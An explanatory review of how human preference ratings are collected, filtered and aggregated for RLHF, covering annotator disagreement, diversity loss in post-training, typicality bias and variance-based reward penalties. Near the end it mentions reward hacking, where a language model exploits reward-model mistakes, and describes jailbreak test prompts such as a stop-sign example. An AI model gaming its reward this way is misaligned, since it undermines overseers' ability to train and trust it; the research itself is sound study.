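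Replacing human annotators with AI may hide more of their disagreement. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had models predict how human votes would split on hate speech, emotion and the helpfulness of responses. They compared ordinary chat models with related models trained to reason about problems with one checkable answer. On the items that divided people most, the reasoning models came closer to the true split than the chat models in only 18% of comparisons.

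### The case for filtering

Annotators make mistakes, and a reward model can't separate the mistaken ratings from the rest. If each of five annotators has a 10% chance of a careless error, 41% of items will contain at least one error, but only 8% will contain two or more. Ni and colleagues used similar reasoning when they built their test set of divisive items, which includes an item only if at least two people disagreed with the majority. HelpSteer2 kept three scores out of five, so two dissenting scores were discarded as readily as one. Dropping only one outlier would remove most careless errors and preserve more of the real splits.

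Filtered data has also produced good reward models. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter model on several datasets and measured its accuracy on RewardBench. It scored 88.8% with HelpSteer2, 73.9% with a much larger dataset from Anthropic, and 66.1% with the first HelpSteer, which had one annotator per response. HelpSteer2 also had clearer instructions and responses from stronger models, so filtering may account for only part of the improvement. Every RewardBench item has one winner, so the benchmark can't measure what filtering does to divisive responses.

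Xu and colleagues want builders to preserve disagreement, but they concede that nobody can yet reliably separate it from error. Written reasons help because a developer can check whether a dissenter found a false claim or just preferred a shorter answer. The annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference had to justify each choice in a sentence or two.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

Another approach is to check whether annotators agree with themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi, Dey and Ferrara searched PRISM and PluriHarms for pairs of nearly identical items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by 15 points or more. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

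In 44 of the PRISM cases, an annotator rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. The researchers judged that 25 of these involved no real preference. For example, one annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to a chatbot's reply to "Hello" on three occasions. Another 14 involved preferences that people seemed to form on the spot. One person gave an 87 and later a 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

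These inconsistencies don't simply cancel out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close votes, but it probably wouldn't consistently raise or lower the ratings.

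The scale may explain part of that pattern. An annotator who rates nearly every harmful prompt close to 100 has much less room to give inconsistent ratings than one who averages 60. High harm ratings could therefore make annotators look consistent even if they think no more carefully than anyone else.

Checking whether annotators agree with themselves over time seems a better filter than checking whether they agree with others. An annotator who loves a response that everyone else dislikes will pass if they love it again next week, but HelpSteer2's procedure would remove their score. The self-consistency check can't catch annotators who consistently read "helpful" in different ways, such as one who takes it to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Fixing that requires clearer instructions.

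Checking annotators' self-consistency also costs money, because people have to repeat some of their work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests models only on pairs where someone had called one response much better, because "slightly better" judgements had low consistency. That removes weak opinions and keeps strong ones, including those that few people share. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown whether filters based on self-consistency lead to better reward models.

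## Tests on trained reward models and language models

If ratings penalize divisive or unusual responses, a trained model should write fewer of them. Researchers have seldom counted either kind directly. In most studies, they sample many responses to one prompt and measure how varied they are. Variety can fall because raters disliked unusual responses, but it can also fall during training that uses no ratings.

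### How much variety training removes

Post-training is all the training that follows the text-prediction stage, including fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences and reinforcement learning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the variety of responses after each stage in Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers published a copy from every stage. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt in 15 tasks and calculated how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the raw model's variety. Olmo's Think version reasons before it answers, Instruct answers directly, and the RL-Zero versions are made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the raw model.

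| | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | −62 | −38 | skipped |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 | skipped |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 | −7 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 | 93 |

The largest losses came from fine-tuning, where the model imitates example responses without any ratings. Think's examples came from only two other models, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this made its loss larger. GPT models judged some of Instruct's preference pairs, and the reinforcement learning used rewards that a program can check. Human rating scales can therefore directly explain little of Olmo's loss. They may have influenced it indirectly, because the companies behind the models that wrote the examples may have trained them on human ratings.

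Part of the drop in variety is good, because it comes from the model making fewer mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct responses, 83% of the drop remained on an instruction-following task, but only 38% remained on one programming task.

For short stories, 16 samples from the raw model contained the equivalent of about 6.9 distinct stories, while 16 from each of the finished Think and Instruct models contained about 2.6. Yet a language model judge preferred the finished models' stories to the raw model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero versions kept nearly all of the raw model's variety but won only about half of their comparisons with it, so they were no better at writing stories.

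Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) found in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* that the loss of variety from post-training grows with model size. They had Qwen and Llama models of up to 72 billion parameters write stories beginning "Once upon a time", then measured how much the genre, location, main character's name and five other features varied. Larger raw models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger post-trained models mostly wrote less varied ones. The researchers also fine-tuned models on example responses, without using ratings. The models that matched the examples most closely gave the least varied responses, and adding more examples reduced variety further.

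More examples had the opposite effect in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, where Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) fine-tuned four small chat models on people's answers to large surveys. Before this training, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as answers from two people in three of the four models. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human rate. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than people and others less varied, and fine-tuning moved both groups toward the human level.

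The two findings are compatible if fine-tuned models reproduce the variety in their training examples. Polished responses from a few chatbots make a model's output less varied, while answers from thousands of people can make it more varied. A developer can therefore change the variety a great deal without changing the ratings.

### Which viewpoints remain

Viewpoints are more relevant to divisive responses, because people disagree about them. Karouzos and colleagues included prompts from PRISM, many of them on contested topics. Think lost 78% of its variety on the PRISM prompts, compared with 62% on average. But Think's responses still contradicted each other on a separate measure of logical conflict, while Instruct's mostly stopped doing so. The contradictions may mean that Think still expresses several viewpoints, or just that it is inconsistent.

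In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a disagreement, then tested them on new questions. Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as a collectivist one and an individualist one.

Fine-tuned models soon chose the trained side on nearly all of the new questions, including those about work and family, which Dierking and colleagues had left out of training. The models also favored that side in free-form answers. With more training or a weaker drift penalty, they became harder to steer toward the other side, even with explicit instructions. This was mostly because the models could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view; refusal explained little of it. Further training only on identifying the requested view restored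 much of the lost ability and left the default answers largely unchanged.

This experiment is some of the best evidence on divisive responses, because both answers to each question have reasonable supporters. In the standard runs, though, the training data presented one side as the unanimous favourite, so the experiment shows what can happen when a dataset represents only one side. It does not show that human ratings cause the narrowing. A dataset could become this one-sided if a developer replaced 60–40 votes with majority labels and the same side kept winning.

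### Raters who prefer familiar text

The leading rival explanation for bland responses is typicality bias, a tendency of raters to prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, base it on psychological research showing that people like what they have seen before and trust what is easy to read. They measure familiarity by how probable a raw language model finds the text, and assume that

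reward = true quality + α × log-probability under the raw model

If α is positive, raters reward familiar text beyond what its quality deserves.

To estimate α, they used the first HelpSteer dataset, in which annotators rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model that predicts which response got the higher helpfulness score from the difference in average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). The estimate was 0.57 with one raw model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving from one standard deviation below the average difference to one above it raised the more familiar response's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

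Reinforcement learning then strengthens the preference. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty gives

trained probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true quality/β)

Because the exponent is greater than 1, responses that were already common gain at the expense of equally good rare ones.

The estimated α applies to the average log-probability per token, but this formula uses the total, so α must first be divided by the response's length. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.05, the exponent is about 1.57 for a 20-token joke and 1.06 for a 200-token answer. If the raw model writes one such joke four times as often as an equally good one, training would raise the ratio from 4 to about 9. For two equally good 200-token answers, the ratio would rise only from 4 to about 4.3. Typicality bias may thus sharpen the choice among short responses much more than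 among long ones.

This effect doesn't depend on the rating scale. Suppose every rater's latent opinion is 4.2 for a river metaphor and 3.9 for an equally original glacier metaphor, only because the river is more familiar. Any scale fine enough to show the difference will put the river first, as will a pairwise comparison. The mean, the median and a majority vote will also favor the river, because every rater does. Extending the scale to 7 wouldn't remove this bias.

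The HelpSteer result fits this account, since only one annotator rated each response in that dataset and there were no scores to average. But Zhang, Yu and colleagues did not vary the rating format, so they did not test whether the bias is equally strong in every format.

Equally correct responses can also differ in quality. Familiar wording may be clearer or better organized, in which case raters were right to find it more helpful. In a second test, on four more preference datasets, the preferred response was the more familiar one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Those pairs weren't matched even for correctness, and GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets. Both tests concern unusual responses, and neither measures whether raters disagreed about them.

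Zhang, Yu and colleagues also show that the trained model can still produce much of the lost variety when prompted differently. One model gave the same joke about cars all five times it was asked for one. When they asked it for several jokes with a probability for each, it gave five different ones. Across creative writing tasks, this method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary prompting.

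### Training that concentrates on the top response

The training algorithm can cause a similar loss even when the ratings are perfect. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average reward. Without a drift penalty, that policy always gives the top-scoring response, even if another response scores almost as well. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore attributes the loss to the goal of maximizing average reward, and treats the drift penalty as only a way to offset it, which developers have to tune.

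GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the usual training objective reduces variety whichever algorithm is used. Common conditions for this include a weak drift penalty and equal rewards for different correct answers.

When two responses get equal rewards, the best policy writes them in the same ratio as the raw model. If the raw model writes an ordinary solution 20 times as often as an unusual one, and raters give both full marks, the best policy still writes the ordinary one 20 times as often.

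Training can also turn a narrow majority into a near-exclusive preference for one response, just as it magnifies a small gap in average scores. If 55% of raters prefer one of two responses that start out equally likely, the Bradley-Terry gap is about 0.2. With β at 0.05, the first response ends up with roughly 98% of the pair's combined probability. The second gets only about 2%, although 45% of raters preferred it. The votes contained enough information to preserve both responses, but the training goal doesn't require preserving them.

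One remedy is to change that goal. The method in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each reward by the response's current probability, so the model learns to produce responses in proportion to their rewards. Dierking and colleagues instead let the developer set how often each viewpoint should appear, then maximize reward within that constraint.

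In Olmo 3, the size of the effect depended on the task and the earlier training. On grade-school maths problems, where one method can come to dominate, reinforcement learning reduced the variety of Instruct's responses by an amount equal to 37% of the raw model's variety. But it slightly increased the average variety of Think's responses, which fine-tuning had already reduced.

### Reward models as judges of writing

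We can also test reward models directly, by checking whether they recognize original writing that people agree is good. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) present WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of responses in English and Chinese, in genres from poetry to product manuals. They removed responses with factual or serious grammatical errors and pairs with large differences in length. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative. A model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the response the annotators preferred.

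| Reward model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard models that output only a score | 46.8% to 62.6% | 51.2% to 55.6% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, reasons first | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B, reasons first | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reasons first | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The standard reward models averaged 52.7%, little better than guessing. Ying and colleagues contrast this with 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning, but only the best of those three models scored that high, and only in English. The three averaged about 65% across both languages. General-purpose language models acting as judges averaged 53.9%, and those that reasoned first did no better than the others.

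The standard models' low average also has ordinary explanations. One of the four was built for mathematics, and two have identical reported English scores in seven of the eight genres, which could be a copying error.

A reward model that consistently favored predictable responses over original ones would score well below 50%. An average near 50% suggests that these models mostly fail to identify which response people found more creative. Such models would give a language model little reward for originality, but they wouldn't penalize it. Some models scored far below 50% in particular genres, such as 21.7% for English scripts. But most of the script scores are multiples of 1/23, so that genre probably had only about 23 pairs.

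Standard reward models do much better when their training data contains the relevant preferences. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit writing forum, using readers' upvotes to decide which story was better. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model picked the more popular story in 78% of new pairs. A model that chose between the stories directly also reached 78%, but adding written reasoning lowered this to 72%. The best general-purpose judge reached 73%.

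Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs of stories and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour, while many losers were dry or confusing. A Bradley-Terry reward model can evidently learn to favour surprising writing if enough readers do. The contrast with WritingPreferenceBench also makes it doubtful that explicit reasoning is what standard reward models lack.

Both benchmarks concern writing quality and, at most, unusual responses, and neither can test for a penalty on divisive ones. Ying and colleagues accepted a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better response and its score was at least one point higher. Fein and colleagues dropped pairs with similar numbers of upvotes. A story that half of its readers loved and half disliked could still appear in either benchmark, but it would not be labeled as divisive.

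### Whether experts and crowds value novelty

Ordinary annotators may reward novelty less than professional writers do. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined this using two existing preference datasets of 450 comparisons each. They had GPT-5 count the novel phrases in each passage, then tested whether people preferred the passage with more of them. The odds ratio was 1.88 for expert writers and 1.24 for a public crowd, where 1 means no relationship. The crowd result fell just short of statistical significance.

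The comparison between the two groups is imperfect because they read different texts. The experts compared trained writers' imitations of famous authors with imitations by language models, while the crowd compared responses from two models. Novel phrases may have predicted the experts' choices partly because human writers used more of them. The estimates are also imprecise enough that chance could explain the gap. Both ratios are above 1, so they show no sign that the crowd disliked novelty as GPT-5 measured it.

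This doesn't necessarily contradict typicality bias, because the two studies measure different things. GPT-5's task was to identify phrases that would strike a reader as original. A phrase can also have a low probability under a raw language model because it is awkward or wrong. Saakyan and colleagues had 26 professional writers judge phrases from human and model fiction, and counted a phrase as creative if it was novel, made sense and fitted its context. Rarer phrases were more likely to qualify, but the writers still judged about 91% of the rarest quarter not to be creative. Raters who prefer familiar text may often be reacting to real flaws in the alternative.

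### More predictable writers, nearly unchanged judges

Training could also narrow a model's taste, which would matter because developers increasingly use language models instead of human raters. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two small open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through post-training. At each stage, the model wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

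The stories became more predictable after training, as measured by a raw model from the other family. Surprisal per token was 7.0% to 9.2% lower for the trained OLMo-2 models than for their raw model, and 24% to 25% lower for Zephyr than for its raw model. Nearly all of this change came with fine-tuning on examples, before any preference training.

When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which story was better, the judging hardly changed, and no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by even one percentage point. With only ten writing prompts, they could not rule out increases of up to 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. Each pair also matched stories from different training stages, so a preference for unpredictable writing could look the same as a preference for writing from an earlier stage.

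None of the trained judges could reliably pick a real story over the same words in random order when asked which text was more creative, although all of them could when asked which was better. Fine-tuned Zephyr chose the scrambled words as more creative 87% of the time. Developers who want to use a small model judge to reward originality should therefore first check that it can reject nonsense.

Nik Khah and Bahreini then tried to make pairs of equally good stories that differed only in predictability, but failed. Asking Zephyr for an improbable story did not make its writing less predictable, which fits the finding of Zhang, Yu and colleagues that their similar prompts work better with more capable models. Sampling more randomly made the writing less predictable but damaged the stories. In one, a map shows a river that supposedly vanished centuries ago, and a character then asks why the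 river is missing from the map. The least predictable of Zephyr's ordinary stories also included broken ones.

The two researchers scored eight pairs from 1 to 5 for coherence without knowing how each story had been made. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or below, compared with one of the more predictable ones. They judged the more predictable story better in six pairs. But one of the less predictable stories scored 4.5, and they found it better and more creative than the other story in its pair. Eight pairs from one small model are too few to estimate how often unusual writing is bad, but they show why a study of bias against unusual responses has to measure quality separately. These tests provide no direct evidence about divisive responses, because the two researchers settled their differences and recorded one score per story.

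### Experiments that change the ratings and then train a model

In a direct test, researchers would collect judgements of the same responses on different scales, or combine the same judgements by different rules, and then train a copy of the same model on each set of results. A separate panel would rate the trained models' responses, and the researchers would keep each person's scores so that they could count the divisive responses. The examples, the drift penalty, and any filtering of disputed items or penalty for uncertain rewards would also have to stay the same.

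A few studies have done parts of this. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on scores and on comparisons, but they measured overall win rates, not how much people disagreed about the chosen responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared reward models trained on majority labels with ones trained on every vote, but did not train language models with them.

The simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues showed the predicted effect in its simplest form, but it involved no language model. Dierking and colleagues trained language models and, in some runs, flipped 25% or 45% of the preference labels at random to imitate disagreement. This varied how mixed the votes were but kept the scale and the aggregation rule the same. None of these experiments measured whether a longer scale or a different way of combining scores leads a language model to write divisive responses more often.

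## Ways to combine ratings, and the case for penalizing disagreement

Even with honest ratings on a suitable scale, a developer has to combine several people's ratings of a response into one reward. The rule for combining them can decide whether a divisive response wins. Some rules reward disagreement and others penalize it, and there are serious safety reasons to penalize it.

### Three responses, eight rules

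Suppose five people rate three responses from 1 to 5. Everyone gives A a 4. B divides them, with scores of 5, 5, 5, 2 and 1. C gets one 5 and four 3s. The variance of the scores is 0 for A, 3.04 for B and 0.64 for C.

| Aggregation rule | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 3.6 | 3.4 | A |
| Median | 4 | 5 | 3 | B |
| Low quantile (second-lowest score) | 4 | 2 | 3 | A |
| Share of 5s | 0% | 60% | 20% | B |
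| One enthusiast decides (any 5 is enough) | fails | passes | passes | B and C |
| Mean + 0.1 × variance | 4.00 | 3.90 | 3.46 | A |
| Mean + 0.2 × variance | 4.00 | 4.21 | 3.53 | B |
| Mean of the three closest scores | 4 | 5 | 3 | B |

Carson and colleagues estimated the bonus of 0.1 per unit of variance from scientists' choices, and it leaves A ahead of B. But they used a nine-point scale, and the equivalent rate on a five-point scale is about 0.2, which puts B ahead. The order changes at a rate of about 0.13, so a developer who used the scientists' rate without converting it would rank A ahead instead of B.

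Pairwise comparisons can also favor different responses depending on how they are combined. If people's opinions of each response are unrelated to their opinions of the other two, 60% prefer B to A, and a majority also prefer B to the third response. Yet A has a higher Borda count than B because it wins 60% of its comparisons on average, while B wins 57%. Bradley-Terry scores follow the Borda count, so they also rank A above B.

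C wins only when one enthusiastic rater can decide the result, and even then it ties with B. A bonus for variance can't put C first, because B has both a higher mean and a higher variance. Such a bonus mostly helps responses that many people love and some dislike, so it does little for a response that only one person loves.

### What the rules assume and how raters could exploit them

Taking the mean assumes that the steps between scores are equal and that all raters use the same unit. The mean is also easy to manipulate because every score affects it. A rater who prefers B could lower their score for A from 4 to 1, and A's mean would drop to 3.4, below B's 3.6.

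Taking the median requires only that the scores can be ranked, and exaggerated scores rarely change it. B's two critics can't lower its median of 5, however harshly they score it. But for the same reason, B would still win if both critics had correctly judged it dangerous.

Scoring a response by a low quantile of its ratings gives objections more weight than praise. Using the lowest rating gives every rater a veto, including careless and dishonest ones. The second-lowest rating is safer because two people have to object for the score to be low, though it still doesn't reflect how much everyone else liked the response.

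Counting 5s treats every rating from 1 to 4 the same, so response A gets 0%, just like a response that everyone rates 1. Raters can help their favourites by giving 5s freely, and honest raters with different standards will distort the count unintentionally.

Letting a single 5 decide the outcome works worse as panels grow. In the earlier ordered-probit example, about 8% of raters give a 5 to a bad, divisive response with a mean opinion of 1.7 and a spread of 2. The chance that at least one rater gives it a 5 is 34% in a panel of five and more than 80% in a panel of 20. The rule therefore needs a limit on how often each rater can use it.

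A variance bonus assumes that disagreement is a sign of value, but it can also reward hostility. Suppose a response's score is its mean rating plus 0.2 times the variance, and four raters give it a 5 while a fifth dislikes it. The response scores 4.69 if the fifth rater gives it a 2 and 4.71 if they give it a 1. Because the harsher rating raises the score, a critic who understood the rule would give it a 2.

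Linton, a professor of operations management, proposes a more elaborate bonus for research grants, based on the Black-Scholes formula that investors use to price financial options. An option lets its holder buy a share at a fixed price. It is worth more when the share price is volatile, because the holder gains from a large rise and can decline to buy after a fall. Linton suggests treating the spread of reviewers' scores like this volatility.

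Disagreement deserves a bonus when the user can discard the failures, as the holder of a financial option can. A novelist who keeps one of five opening lines can do this, but someone who acts on a single medical answer can't.

The essay *Unusual social processes that could be (or are being) trialled today* describes a more extreme idea called fund-by-variance, in which a funder supports only projects that divide reviewers. One argument for it is that other funders will support the projects everyone likes, but a developer can't leave the uncontroversial work to others, because its model has to answer all of its users' questions. Variance is also highest when ratings split evenly between 1s and 5s, so a language model trained to maximize it would learn to give responses that half its raters dislike.

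### Funders that let one enthusiast decide

Some research funders have tried a limited version of the enthusiast rule, usually called a golden ticket or wildcard. *Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) describes how each reviewer can choose one proposal per funding call to support directly, even if the rest of the panel disagrees. A reviewer who uses the ticket on a merely good proposal can't use it on a better one in the same call.

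Denmark's Villum Foundation uses such a rule in a programme for risky ideas in science and engineering. According to its *Villum Experiment selection process* for 2025, three of the panel's 21 members rate each application without knowing who submitted it, and the members never meet. Each member has one "decisive vote", and the foundation tries to fund every application that receives one. With only three reviewers per application, one enthusiast would otherwise struggle to outweigh two sceptics.

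The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany gave a wild card to jurors who did meet. In its 2017 round, eight jurors discussed 119 shortlisted applications and approved 17 directly. One of the 17 was approved because a juror used a wild card to overrule the others.

According to Feliciani, reviewers who choose before any discussion are less exposed to their colleagues' opinions, but they may waste their tickets on proposals that would win anyway. Letting them choose after a discussion can avoid that waste, but they may decide not to use a ticket when they learn that everyone else dislikes the proposal. A ticket for annotators would resemble the Danish design, because annotators usually work alone.

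Some evidence suggests that these schemes change which projects get funded. Science|Business' *US National Science Foundation looks to shake up funding with ‘Golden Ticket’* (2023) reports that a sizable share of Villum's successful grants would have failed under a consensus system. But Villum had also introduced anonymous applications, so golden tickets may explain only part of the difference, and the projects chosen this way aren't necessarily better.

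It will take years to learn whether the projects are better, because few proposals win through a ticket alone. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) planned a pilot on research close to the market, where results come sooner. An NSF official told Science|Business that judging the effect on fundamental research could take 15 to 20 years. According to Feliciani, NSF had published no progress report as of October 2025. Aarhus University's *A study of the influence of blind peer review* describes a project, funded by the Villum Foundation itself, to examine the Danish scheme.

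Good Science Project's *High-Risk, High-Reward Research* recommends golden tickets and suggests that scores with two peaks may indicate risky projects with large potential rewards. The trials don't yet support this, and the citation study by Barnett and colleagues found no such pattern among funded projects.

A dataset builder could test golden tickets much faster. Each annotator could mark a few responses a week as exceptional and explain why, and other people could rate those responses within days. To limit personal bias, Feliciani suggests asking reviewers for a similar justification, including why they expect others to reject the proposal.

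### Reward models that keep the spread of opinion

To use a low quantile or the share of 5s as a training reward, a developer needs a reward model that predicts the distribution of people's ratings for a new response.

An ordinal reward model, which uses only the order of the scores, is a partial step in that direction. A common form gives each response one latent score s and learns thresholds t that apply to all responses:

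P(rating above k) = 1 / (1 + e^(t_k − s))

Raising s moves the predicted ratings toward 5, and lowering it moves them toward 1. With thresholds that suit ordinary responses, no value of s predicts many 1s and many 5s for the same response, so this model can't describe B well. The model needs a second number for the spread, as in the ordered-probit model.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem with a model that predicts the share of raters giving each score. They measure how divisive a response is by multiplying its predicted shares of 1s and 5s. B would get 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12, while A and C would get 0.

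They then applied this model to responses from five leading language models on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts with the most divisive responses. In 42% of these prompts, some models complied and others refused. Another 16% were ambiguous requests that the models handled differently. The sharpest disagreements were thus often about safety or unclear instructions, which matters for whether a developer should reward or penalize divisive responses.

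Distributional preference learning, developed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, estimates the spread from pairwise comparisons. Its simpler version gives each response a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and assumes that opinions follow a bell curve. When an annotator prefers A to B, the loss is

loss = −log Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

Φ means the same as in the ordered-probit formula. The loss is small when the model gave the annotator's choice a high probability.

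Choices between responses, even without ratings, can reveal the spread of opinion about a response, because a divisive response's results are less predictable. Suppose two responses have the same mean opinion of 4.3, but one has a spread of 0.5 and the other a spread of 2. Against a weak competitor with a mean of 3 and a spread of 0.5, the first wins 97% of the time and the second 74%. Against a strong competitor with a mean of 5 and the same spread of 0.5, the first wins 16% of the time and the second 37%. With many such results, the model can estimate the spread, σ.

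This is consistent with the proof that anonymous comparisons can't always reveal average utility, because the method adds information by assuming that opinions follow a bell curve. If they don't, its estimates can be wrong. A second, more flexible version spreads each response's probability over a fixed set of evenly spaced utility values, so it can represent two opposed camps.

The loss above also assumes that a person's opinions of the two responses are unrelated. Zhang and colleagues object that people rate similar responses similarly. They replaced the denominator with

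√(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B))

where the correlation ρ is higher for pairs that more annotators called tied. They also trained on ties and on the difference between slight and strong preferences, which the original loss ignores. On MultiPref, accuracy at predicting annotators' choices rose from 53.3% with the original loss to 66.4%. The earlier figures for detecting disagreement came from this improved version, and they were still modest. A developer can therefore estimate which responses are divisive, but not reliably enough to trust the estimate for a single response.

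### The case for penalizing disagreement

Once a reward model predicts a spread of ratings, a developer can penalize responses that some people would strongly dislike. The best reason to do this is that a single objection, for instance to dangerous medical advice, can matter more than all the praise. Zhang and colleagues mention a policy of refusing if anyone thinks complying is unsafe, which means following the most cautious rater.

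Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind on data from Anthropic. Annotators had judged half the comparisons by which response was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained reward models on the combined data without recording which instruction applied to which pair.

They then used jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into giving a harmful response. One is a request for a Wikipedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. For each prompt, the reward model scored a harmful response and a safe one. The cautious versions used the 0.01 quantile as the score, which is the value that only 1% of the predicted utilities fall below.

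| Reward model | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, using the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, using the low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed utility values, using the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
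| Fixed utility values, using the low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring responses by the low quantile reduced the preference for harmful responses from 25.1% in the standard model to 13.4%. Accuracy fell by 2 points, but that drop came from changing the type of reward model. Within the final model, switching from the mean to the low quantile more than halved the rate of harmful choices and left accuracy unchanged. In the stop-sign example, the harmful response had a higher mean than the safe response but also a higher variance, so its low quantile was lower.

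These are good results for safety, although Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only reward models and did not train language models with them. The helpfulness test, like RewardBench, records only one winner per pair, so it reveals little about divisive responses.

The penalty for those responses could be very large. For a bell curve, the 0.01 quantile is μ − 2.33σ. The earlier consensual response, with a mean of 4.0 and a spread of 0.5, would score about 2.8. A divisive response with a spread of 2 would need a mean of about 7.5 to match it. A higher quantile would penalize divisive responses less but presumably also block fewer harmful ones.

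The spread in this experiment came from two different instructions, so it doesn't show that penalizing differences in taste makes a model safer. A developer who knows which instruction each annotator followed can train separate models for helpfulness and harm and choose how to combine them. That would penalize the harmful answer about the stop sign without penalizing an odd poem. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that the low quantile is useful when nobody recorded the instructions, or when annotators privately interpreted the same instructions differently.

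### Where a variance penalty comes from

There is also a mathematical case for a penalty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from the problem of reward hacking, in which a language model learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes. They treat the reward for a response as uncertain and imagine an adversary who can replace the predicted distribution of rewards with a worse one. The adversary pays a cost, set by a constant β, for moving far from the prediction. The worst result the adversary can achieve is

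cautious reward = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β))

where r is the uncertain reward. If r follows a bell curve, this simplifies to

cautious reward = μ − σ²/2β

When β is very large, the adversary can change nothing, and the reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, the reward approaches the lowest possible value. Three rules that developers had used separately (the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance) are therefore special cases or approximations of one formula.

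Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and for the penalty on drifting from the starting model, but they say that this is for simplicity and that the two could differ. The derivation therefore doesn't fully determine the size of the penalty for disagreement.

It doesn't settle the sign either. If one averages over the uncertainty without imagining an adversary, a similar calculation gives

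optimistic reward = β × log(average of e^(r/β))

which is μ + σ²/2β for a bell curve. Hahami and colleagues prefer the cautious version because they want to prevent reward hacking. We can see how much depends on that choice by treating the five ratings of each response as equally likely rewards, with β at 0.5.

| Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, full formula | 4.00 | 1.74 | 3.11 |
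| Cautious, μ − σ²/2β | 4.00 | 0.56 | 2.76 |
| Optimistic, full formula | 4.00 | 4.75 | 4.23 |

The cautious formula ranks the responses A, C, B, and the optimistic one ranks them B, C, A. The optimistic formula puts C above A even though only one rater was enthusiastic about C.

Penalizing variance directly can produce a reward lower than any score a rater could give, as with B's 0.56 in the table. Hahami and colleagues warn that the shorter formula can be too pessimistic in this way when β is small, though they recommend it as the default for small samples.

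The variance penalty can also lower a response's reward when someone rates it more highly. If the one rater who gave C a 5 had given it a 3 like everyone else, its reward would have been 3. The 5 lowers the reward to 2.76 under the variance penalty but raises it to 3.11 under the full formula. In general, when σ²/2β is subtracted, raising a score can lower the total once that score is more than β above the mean. A developer worried about harm should therefore use the full formula or a low quantile, because raising a rating never lowers either one.

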